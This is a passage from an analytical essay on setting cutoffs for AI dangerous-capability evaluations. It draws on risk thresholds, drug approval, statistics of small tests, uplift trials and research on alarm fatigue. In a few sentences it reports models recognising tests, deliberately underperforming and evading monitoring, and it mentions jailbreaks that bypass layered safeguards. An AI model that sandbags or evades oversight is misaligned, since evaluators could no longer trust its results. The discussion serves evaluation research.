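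Test flights would take too long to check the aviation limit, so engineers calculate the probability of an accident instead. They work out how combinations of failures could lead to one and use the failure rates of the parts, which they know from testing and fleet records. For example, if a plane has three independent control systems and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

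That calculation fails if one cause can disable all three systems. AI safeguards are especially vulnerable because attackers look for such causes. A single jailbreak might get past both a model's refusals and the filter on its output. The few records of AI misuse are also incomplete, because criminals and victims have reasons to keep attacks secret.

Even good data don't determine how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues report that the limit on the probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year across industries and countries. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere. Some regulators are especially averse to large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is once in 100,000 years for 10 deaths but once in a billion years for 1,000 deaths, so an accident 100 times as deadly must be 10,000 times as rare.

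As an illustration for AI, Campos and colleagues use a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At that limit, the chance of at least one such event over ten years would be about 65%. Stating the limit as a number makes it easy to see how lenient it is.

### Using a risk threshold directly or indirectly

Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to use such a limit. A developer can use it *directly* by estimating the risk of a planned release and comparing it with the limit. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and estimates again. A developer can also use the limit *indirectly*, to set its capability thresholds. It models how capabilities could lead to harm, then works out the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit without stronger safeguards. At release, it only has to test whether the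 model has reached that level.

They recommend relying mainly on the indirect method for now, because developers can measure capabilities much more reliably than risk. Estimating risk takes modelling and expert judgment, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them. They still want developers to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds, because otherwise a company might unknowingly tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. They would also let direct risk estimates inform but not settle a launch decision, in case a capability threshold is wrong or out of date.

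The indirect method still needs a risk estimate, and the estimate is just as uncertain. The main advantage is that the company makes the estimate before it knows which launch will depend on it, and outsiders have time to check it. The disadvantage is that the estimate becomes outdated as attackers multiply or defences improve.

The same reasoning can produce a safeguard threshold. If society would accept $1 billion a year in added cybercrime from a model that would otherwise add $67.9 billion, the safeguards must cut criminals' effective access to 1.5% of what a public release would give them. This limit ranges from 7.4% down to 0.74% across the plausible range of global cybercrime losses.

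### How drug approval could allow for severity

Drug regulators face a similar choice with much better data. They normally accept a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, whatever disease it treats. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what that rate should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. Regulators call approving an ineffective drug a false positive, but the equivalent error in AI safety, releasing a model that should have been held back, is a miss.

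Montazerhodjat and Lo scored each disease from 0 to 1 by adding the deaths it causes to the years people live with disability from it, then dividing by the number of people who have it or die of it. They used this score as the harm per patient of rejecting a drug that works. For the harm per patient of approving a useless drug, they used the score for the side effects of medical treatment, which was 0.07 by the same method. They assumed that half of the drugs tested work. Then they looked for the trial size and cutoff with the least expected harm, including harm to patients in the trial and to those waiting for its result.

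| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The usual 2.5% threshold is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives optimal thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

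The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If only 1 in 10 of the drugs tested worked, the cutoff formula from the last section would give a best rate of about 8.5% for a pancreatic cancer trial of the same size. Using one figure for side effects is also crude, since cancer drugs are often more toxic than others. Regulators still tend to start from a fixed error rate. *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on the US drug regulator's guidance for trials that use prior information, criticizes the guidance because the first method it proposes is to calibrate the trial to the false-positive rate.

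The same principle applies to AI, so the tolerated error rate should depend on what people lose by waiting. A model that finds software flaws defenders can't find in any other way should have a more lenient cutoff than one more general chatbot that poses the same danger. But the numbers from medicine don't apply to AI. Health statisticians have detailed counts of death and disability, and a drug's side effects fall on the patients who take it, whereas an AI model can harm any number of people who never used it.

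### Are rough numbers better than none?

The main argument for numerical estimates is that they make disagreements visible. Most AI thresholds use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls too vague to enforce consistently. Two experts can accept the phrase even if one takes it to mean a 5% increase in attacks and the other a doubling. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing figures will let experts find exactly where they disagree.

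Anterola and colleagues' work shows the benefit of numerical estimates. They took the 60% success rate for attacks on company networks from the simulation, but multiplying estimates for each step of an attack gave 8.4%. They published both figures without resolving the conflict. Using the lower one would reduce the $12 billion estimate for ransomware to $1.7 billion, a difference that a report calling the risk "high" would have hidden.

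Critics worry about false precision, and a figure like $67.9 billion looks more certain than the guesses behind it. A company could also choose its numbers to justify a launch. If it lowered each of four factors by 30%, the estimated risk would fall by 76%, and the changes would be hard to detect because experts' estimates differ so much. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty in this way, and suggest having separate assessors, some from outside the company, estimate each step.

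A company can manipulate its estimates to justify a launch, but it can also justify one without numbers, which leaves outsiders less to check. It is better to publish ranges and rely only on conclusions that hold across them. By this standard, Anterola and colleagues' conclusion about public access is stronger than their conclusion about vetted access. Their estimate for public access stays above $1 billion across the whole range of cybercrime losses. Their central estimate for vetted access is below $1 billion, but it would exceed that if their guess about how well vetting works were wrong by a factor of just over three.

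### When the cost of a miss is uncertain by a factor of ten

If the base rate in the worked case stays at 10% but the cost ratio of 20 is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the best cutoff changes greatly.

| Miss relative to false alarm | Sensitivity | Best cutoff | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | d′ = 1.5 | 1.75 | 40% | 4% |
| 20 | d′ = 1.5 | 0.22 | 90% | 41% |
| 200 | d′ = 1.5 | −1.32 | 99.8% | 91% |
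| 2 | d′ = 3 | 2.00 | 84% | 2% |
| 20 | d′ = 3 | 1.23 | 96% | 11% |
| 200 | d′ = 3 | 0.47 | 99.4% | 32% |

With the weaker test, two reasonable people who disagree tenfold about the cost of a miss will want very different policies. Agreeing about costs matters less with a more sensitive test, because each tenfold change in the ratio moves the cutoff by 2.3/d′, and doubling d′ halves that shift.

Underestimating the cost of a miss is also worse than overestimating it. Suppose a developer with the weaker test uses the cutoff for a ratio of 20. If the true ratio is 200, the mistake adds 1.5F to the expected cost per model, where F is the cost of a false alarm. If the true ratio is 2, it adds only 0.24F.

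A developer that considers 2, 20 and 200 equally likely values for the cost of a miss should use their average, 74, rather than the middle value, because expected loss rises in proportion to that cost. With a cost of 74, the cutoff is −0.65, and the developer would halt 98% of hazardous models and 74% of safe ones. Uncertainty about how bad a miss could be is therefore a reason for a lower cutoff.

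### Would an unlimited cost forbid every release?

Some people regard human extinction as infinitely bad. If the cost of a miss were infinite, a developer would have to halt any model with a nonzero probability of being hazardous. No test can reduce that probability to zero, so the developer could never release any model, even one that only checks spelling.

But halting a model could also lead to a catastrophe, for example if the model would have helped scientists stop a pandemic. If both choices carry some chance of an infinite loss, both expected losses are infinite, so the developer can't use them to decide. The developer could choose whichever made catastrophe less likely, but it would then have to ignore every other loss, even if that meant giving up a cure for cancer to reduce the chance of extinction by one in a trillion.

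Assigning extinction a very large but finite cost avoids this problem. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each gives $80 quadrillion. If a false alarm costs $1 billion, the developer should halt a model when its chance of causing extinction is above about 1 in 80 million. The threshold would be lower if future generations count. This rule would allow a spelling checker, which has no plausible way of killing everyone. For a powerful new model, it would be nearly as strict as a rule based on an infinite cost, because no existing evaluation could show that the risk is that small.

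## How well do evaluations tell hazardous models from safe ones?

The worked case used invented values of d′, and nobody seems to have measured the real value for an AI safety evaluation. We can still look at the errors that lower it. Some are random and change the result from one run of the test to the next, while systematic errors push it the same way every time, so extra testing doesn't remove them.

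### How much a result can vary by chance

Suppose a model solves 10 of 20 hacking tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 30% to 70%. A developer that halts any model solving at least 60% of the tasks would have about a 25% chance of halting a model whose true rate is 50%, and about an 11% chance of releasing one whose true rate is 70%. With 200 tasks, the chance of each error would be less than 0.5%.

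If every safe model had a true rate of 50% and every hazardous one 70%, the 20-task test would have a d′ of about 1.9, and using four times as many tasks would double it. But true rates vary among safe models and among hazardous ones, so the two curves would overlap somewhat no matter how many tasks the testers used.

Tests of specialized skills tend to be small because experts have to write and check every task. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds that the usual formula makes error bars too narrow for small tests. In simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model fails every task, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never succeed. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which gives the 30% to 70% range above, or a simple Bayesian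 alternative.

A run with no failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model gives no harmful answers in 100 attempts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be near 3%. Kaur calculates that testers need 299 clean results to have less than a 5% chance of passing a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that. But a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests would have a 59% chance of getting through AdvBench without a failure.

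No affordable set of questions is large enough to rule out very rare harms. Testers would need about 3 million answers, none of them harmful, to rule out a rate of one harmful answer in a million. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce 100 harmful answers a day. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such harms and look for other kinds of evidence.

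Graders, which are often AI models themselves, also make mistakes. Suppose a grader flags 95% of harmful answers but also 25% of harmless ones. It would flag 26% of answers from a model that is harmful 2% of the time, and 32% from a model that is harmful 10% of the time. The real difference of 8 percentage points shrinks to less than 6. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) derives a corrected cutoff that keeps the chance of certifying an unsafe model below 5%, even with a very unreliable grader. The drawback is that the grader's mistakes then cause more safe models to fail.

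### When a study is too small to find a difference

Studies with human participants have the same problem, and it is usually worse. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how much Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. Reflection ran the trial to judge the marginal risk of releasing Beam. The report acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant and that nobody checked the plans in a laboratory. A trial like this could easily miss a real difference between the models.

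*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends making such studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. If a study finds no significant difference, researchers should run an *equivalence test* rather than treat that result as evidence of safety. This test checks whether the data show that any effect lies within limits chosen in advance.

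A stricter significance level would make misses more common. A trial that has a 5% chance of missing a dangerous uplift at the usual level of 0.05 would have a 21% chance of missing it at 0.005. The stricter level might be sensible for a journal that wants to avoid publishing false discoveries.

### Running many tests

With 30 independent tests instead of the ten considered earlier, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a safe model has a 79% chance of failing at least one. Real tests overlap, so the true figure is probably lower.

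The standard remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each of the 30 tests could then stop only 0.17% of safe models. If each test has a d′ of 1.5 and a hazard affects the result of only one, the correction would cut that test's chance of catching the hazard from 44% to 8%. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* therefore advises lenient corrections, and asks researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected results.

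Counting only the best of many attempts also raises scores. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company ran each of its autonomous research tests 30 times and usually reported the highest score. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will succeed at least once in 30 attempts 96% of the time. Using the best score is right if an attacker could also try 30 times and recognise a success. But the developer must then set its cutoff for the best of 30 attempts, because models would exceed a cutoff meant for one attempt far too often.

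### Errors that more testing doesn't remove

Weak elicitation causes misses by making a model look less capable than it is. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a piece of machine-learning code. Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard *scaffold* (the software that gives a model its tools and organizes its work) and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 8 hours for a 200-fold speedup and 40 hours for a 300-fold one. By that estimate, the model seemed able to do about a day of expert work with the standard scaffold and more than a working week with the experimental one.

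Anthropic disclosed in an October 2024 entry in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is, because the model can remember benchmark answers that were in its training data. This may cause a false alarm. Opus 4.6 scored 99.8% on a mathematics competition, and Anthropic suspected that contamination had inflated the result. In a safeguard evaluation, however, contamination leads evaluators to miss hazardous models, because a model that has learned to refuse the particular attacks in the test may still comply with new ones.

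Some models can recognise a test or deliberately underperform on it, as OpenAI found with Astra when it pushed the model to evade monitoring. This behaviour makes hazardous models look safer than they are.

An evaluation may also measure the wrong thing. Most are *proxies*, which stand in for misuse that nobody can ethically test. A proxy's result is too high if it leaves out the hard parts of causing harm, and too low if it leaves out some way of causing it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Amazon, in which non-experts planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks with or without a model. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The model sometimes gave expert-level instructions across these domains, but the researchers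 confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. A cutoff based on the quality of the instructions would have produced more alarms than one based on uplift.

If developers knew the size of a systematic error, they could correct for it by moving the cutoff by the same amount. But they rarely know the size, and it changes from model to model. They also can't rely on contamination in one test to cancel out weak elicitation in another.

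### Why rule-out tests stop working

A rule-out test is easier than the dangerous activity it stands in for. For example, a model that can't solve short research problems can't replace a researcher, so failing the test is good evidence of safety. Passing is much weaker evidence of danger, because replacing a researcher takes many other skills.

Suppose 10% of the models a developer tests have some dangerous ability, and 95% of those can solve the rule-out tasks. In an early generation, only 5% of the models without the ability can solve them, so a model that fails has only a 0.6% chance of having the ability. Later, because of general progress, 90% of the models without the ability can also solve the tasks. A model that solves them now has a 10.5% chance of having the ability, barely above the 10% chance it had before the test. Testers call such a test *saturated*.

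Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026 with Opus 4.6. Its policy had a capability threshold, AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 exceeded the cutoffs on most of the automated tests for ruling this out. On the code-speed task, for example, the cutoff was a 100-fold improvement. Anthropic said the tests no longer provided useful evidence but did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

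Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff to judge whether Opus 4.6 met the threshold. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said it was likely or already possible. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

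METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, criticized this evidence in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). One of the five had never directly answered the question. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought there was a 40% chance would have given the same answer as someone who thought there was none. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule out the threshold.

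Following up only with staff who gave alarming answers is another weakness, because it can only reduce the number of such answers. Even if we accept the result of zero out of 16 and treat those staff as a random sample, up to 17% of the company's technical staff could have disagreed. Staff opinions are also only indirect evidence of what the model can do.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to show that a model had not crossed the threshold, and that doing so required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage work, as it had promised to do for models more capable than Opus 4.6's predecessor. For a model that did cross the threshold, the policy required a similar analysis and a level of security that Anthropic already had in place, so a wrong determination probably had little practical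 effect. Applying the extra safeguards anyway is a sensible way to handle an uninformative test, as long as they are not too burdensome.

Most of Anthropic's automated biology tests for the next threshold were also saturated, so the company relied more on experts. In one trial, people with PhD-level training used Opus 4.6 to write protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. The protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had earlier said that fewer than 4.5 would be an important sign of danger, but after consulting experts it lowered this to 1.8, which made the warning harder to trigger. The average was above both figures, so the change didn't affect the outcome.

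The trial was also too inconsistent to show whether the model had improved. People using the previous version, Opus 4.5, made only 5.6 critical failures on average, but they had four days instead of three. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the apparent decline could be due to a failure to draw out the newer model's full abilities.

### A controlled trial of novices in a laboratory

The best public evidence on biological uplift comes from a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that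 together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Staff who graded the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and got further in almost every stage of the work. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

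These results surprised people. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 people with strong forecasting records to predict them. According to Hong and colleagues, respondents predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. By then, an AI model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Experts who set a cutoff using such benchmarks would probably have overestimated how much the models helped novices.

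But the main result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. So few people finished that the trial would miss a doubling of the odds of success 64% of the time. If AI had no effect, it would find no significant difference about 95% of the time. Someone who thought a doubling was 50% likely should therefore lower that only to about 40% after seeing this result. The researchers would have needed roughly 1,100 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a doubling. The pooled estimate is more informative, although they chose that analysis after seeing the results.

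The trial may also have underestimated what the models could do. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right DNA fragments. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which seemed to show that the rest lacked hands-on skill. But the review found that only 29 had used the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been 41% instead of 21%.

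The models in the trial had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes. The trial is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models but poor evidence about current ones. Studies done entirely on computers suggest larger effects. For example, Gupta and colleagues' comparison of uplift studies includes a 4.16-fold improvement from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested novices on biology benchmarks. That study did not include the laboratory work that most of Active Site's participants failed to complete.

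Time is a bigger obstacle to running more trials than cost. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, and four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. METR (2026) put the cost of that trial at $1.9 million, which falls between the estimated costs of two leading biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

Benchmarks are cheap to run, and a low score is still fairly strong evidence that a model can't help much. Once models outperform experts, a large trial becomes more informative because it measures something much closer to the harm. In a post, METR proposes that trials be run about every six months to check the benchmarks, and that companies rely on benchmarks for launches in between. METR warns that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a release, which rules it out for models with published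 weights.

### Modelling the delay before testers notice a danger

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) is an early mathematical treatment of these problems. It places all dangers on a single scale of severity. Each AI model has a true level on this scale, which testers estimate as the highest level any test has detected. A model can't pass a test for a danger beyond its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

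How far it falls short depends on the *test sensitivity function*, r(y), which describes how good the tests are at each level of danger y. (This is different from d′.) If the threshold is at y\* and a model has reached a higher level, yₜ, the probability that testers fail to notice is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to yₜ.

Suppose r is 0.5 at every level. When a model is 2 points past the threshold, the probability that testers haven't noticed is e^(−0.5 × 2), or 37%. At 6 points it is 5%. On average, models would get 2 points past the threshold before the testers noticed. Doubling r would halve that distance.

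The equation also describes test saturation. Beyond the level of the hardest test, r is zero, so the estimate stays the same even as models become more dangerous. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting investment between tests near the current level of ability and tests for much more severe dangers. If developers only built tests for the next small step, a sudden jump in ability could take models past all of them.

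The model assumes that no test can exaggerate a danger, so it leaves out false alarms and can't be used to set a cutoff that balances them against missed dangers. It also can't account for contamination, or for two dangers that don't fit on one scale. Later work fills some of these gaps. *Noisy but Valid* allows for graders that wrongly report harm, and Kaur compares how probable a result is for safe and hazardous models. But Kaur's method doesn't cover the lag as models improve, and all three approaches still need measured error rates.

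### Why error rates are hard to learn

A developer can measure a test's hit rate and false-alarm rate only if it knows which of the models it tested were hazardous. It can learn this, at least in part, about models it released, but not about models whose deployment was halted.

Suppose the developer in the worked case doesn't know its test's d′ or the base rate of hazardous models. Of 1,000 models, it halts 462 and releases 538, 10 of which turn out to be hazardous. If none of the halted models was hazardous, the test's hit rate was zero and its false-alarm rate was 47%. If all of them were, the hit rate was 98% and the false-alarm rate was zero. The developer's records are consistent with both of these cases and with everything in between.

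Medical researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by examining patients who tested negative as well as those who tested positive. The equivalent for AI would be to release a random sample of the models that failed and count how many caused harm, which no responsible developer would do if the potential harm were severe.

Opus 4.6 shows how much evidence can come from releasing a model. METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research. But METR said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It was persuaded partly by its own tests, and partly because the model had been public for months without any credible report of it automating research in a dangerous field. If Anthropic had halted the model's deployment, nobody would have had those months of evidence, and the halt would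 have seemed more justified than it was.

Even releasing a model doesn't fully show whether it was hazardous. If a company adds strong safeguards before launch and no harm follows, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous. There are also few models to learn from, which makes hit rates hard to estimate. Even if a developer knew its tests had caught four out of five hazardous models, it could conclude only that the true hit rate was probably between 38% and 96%.

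A rival's release can help check an evaluation if the rival's model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, since people can then see what happens without strong ones. Developers can also make test cases by training a model to have a particular dangerous skill or hidden flaw, keeping it locked down, and checking whether a separate team finds the problem. This would show how often evaluators find planted hazards, although hazards that arise by accident may be harder to find.

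## Do false alarms make people stop responding?

At the best cutoff in the worked case, about four out of five halts are false alarms. That cutoff is best only if managers still act on the next alarm, and many people doubt that they would. Psychologists call the loss of trust caused by false alarms the *cry-wolf effect*, after Aesop's fable. Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* helped popularize the name. Breznitz warned people in his laboratory that they would get an electric shock, then told them it was cancelled. They showed less fear at the next warning.

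People can be less afraid and still take precautions, so later researchers have looked at what people do. They have found large effects in some laboratory tasks, none among one group of air traffic controllers, and conflicting results for tornado warnings.

### Intensive care

Hospitals have the worst reputation for *alarm fatigue*, in which staff respond more slowly or less often after hearing many alarms that are mostly false or unimportant. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

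Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six serious heart-rhythm problems and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient with a weak heart signal accounted for 45% of all the alarms checked. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Many of the true alarms didn't call for treatment either. The monitors gave about 3,500 alarms for one dangerous fast heart rhythm, excluding true alarms from a patient whose implanted device was already correcting it. Of these, 168 were true, and only 12, all life-threatening, lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment.

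Staff could have prevented many of the alarms without making the monitors less sensitive for everyone. One patient set off 211 alarms an hour, largely because the nurse had left the standard limits in place even though the patient's heart rate was always above them. Staff had also switched on the monitor's pacemaker setting for only a third of the patients with pacemakers.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. Researchers rely mostly on accident reports for evidence of harm. The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the body that accredits American hospitals, describes 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. In a separate case from 2010, monitors signalled that a man with a head injury had a racing heart and falling oxygen, but staff did not come until an hour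 later, after he had stopped breathing.

The Joint Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor, but its figures also point to other causes. In 36 of the 98 events, someone had wrongly turned an alarm off, which may well have resulted from fatigue. In 30, the alarm system was missing or inadequate, and in 25, staff couldn't hear the alarm everywhere they needed to. Hospitals report these events voluntarily, so the Commission warns against using the reports to estimate how often such events happen. The reports also leave out alarms that staff answered in time, so nobody can use them to calculate how much the response rate falls as false alarms increase.

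Newer research hasn't settled the question either. According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, responding to alarms takes up 35% of an intensive-care nurse's working time. But *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have no agreed way of measuring alarm fatigue and no good estimate of how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* reports a 2024 survey of 70 German nurses. Those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer, but the survey was small and relied on self-ratings, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

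### Laboratory experiments

Experimenters can control how many alarms are false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of their participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If 30% of the alarms were true, for example, these participants would respond to about 30% of all alarms. The other 10% responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

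This habit, called *probability matching*, is usually a mistake. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad. Someone who responds every time is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% of alarms is right only 62.5% of the time. Matching is an even bigger mistake when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

People also respond more slowly when fewer alarms are true, as Getty, Swets and colleagues found in an experiment reported in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995). They point out that even a very strict threshold may leave most alarms false.

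Misses also damage trust, but in a different way from false alarms. Researchers distinguish *compliance*, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is getting on with other work while it is silent. In a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, students did a tracking task while an imperfect alarm helped them monitor another system. The students relied on the alarm less when it often missed problems. Frequent false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and the students did worse overall.

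Ignoring an unreliable alarm can be sensible, though. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a simulated flying task and a system that warned of nearby aircraft. As false warnings became more common, the pilots complied less and did better at the flying task.

If false alarms reduce trust, a natural remedy is to raise the cutoff. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn tested this with students playing managers of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 nights, the students chose whether to spend $1,000 on salting the roads, knowing that a freeze on unsalted roads would cost them $5,000. A computer advised salting whenever the chance of freezing reached a threshold that differed between groups. LeClerc's dissertation,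 *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), has the detailed results.

| Threshold for advising salt | Times it advised salt | Share that were false alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Average trust, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 |

Given the costs, 20% was the correct threshold. Raising it to 30% tripled the number of missed freezes without significantly improving trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. At 40%, students followed the advice less, perhaps because it had missed so many freezing nights.

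Telling students the probability of freezing worked better. At the 20% threshold, this information made them follow the advice more often and reduced their average expected cost from $1,050 a night to $991. The lowest possible expected cost was $920. So people who distrust an instruction given alone may accept it if they can see why a 20% chance is enough to act.

The share of false alarms in this experiment ranged only from 53% to 68%. The effect may be larger at 81%, the share in the worked case, and hospital monitors can have an even higher share.

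### Air traffic control

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control, where a system alerts controllers if two aircraft seem likely to pass too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records for 497 of these alerts, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and their aircraft came too close to each other no more often.

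Controllers had often begun to act before the alert sounded because they could already see the problem developing, so the alert was a backup. A student in an alarm experiment or a nurse outside the patient's room usually has less information besides the alarm.

A 47% false-alarm share is also fairly low. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system in which 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months were false. Even skilled professionals might lose trust in an alarm like that.

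### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared deaths and injuries across areas with different false-alarm ratios, using records that began in 1986. They controlled for the strength of the tornado, how early the warning came, and other factors. Tornadoes killed more people where more of the previous warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

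Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and matched their answers to five years of county warning records. A county's actual false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether its residents said they had taken protective action after an alert. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had.

The residents also guessed, on average, that 39% of warnings were false, when the true figure for their counties was about 87%, and their guesses did not correlate with the true figures. Their main feeling after a false alarm was relief. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings, but 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions.

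Simmons and Sutter's evidence is stronger in one respect, because deaths are a better measure than people's memories of what they did. But areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the researchers couldn't control for. Lim and colleagues would have struggled to find a moderate effect even if there was one, since about 30% of their respondents lived in counties where every recorded warning had been false. They also cite a survey of 804 people by Trainor and colleagues, which found that people in counties with more false alarms took less protective action. On balance, false alarms probably make people respond less to tornado warnings, but most people don't stop responding.

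American forecasters have acted on this concern. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they now use a higher threshold for warnings, which reduces false alarms but means they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit despite those risks.

### How fatigue changes the best cutoff

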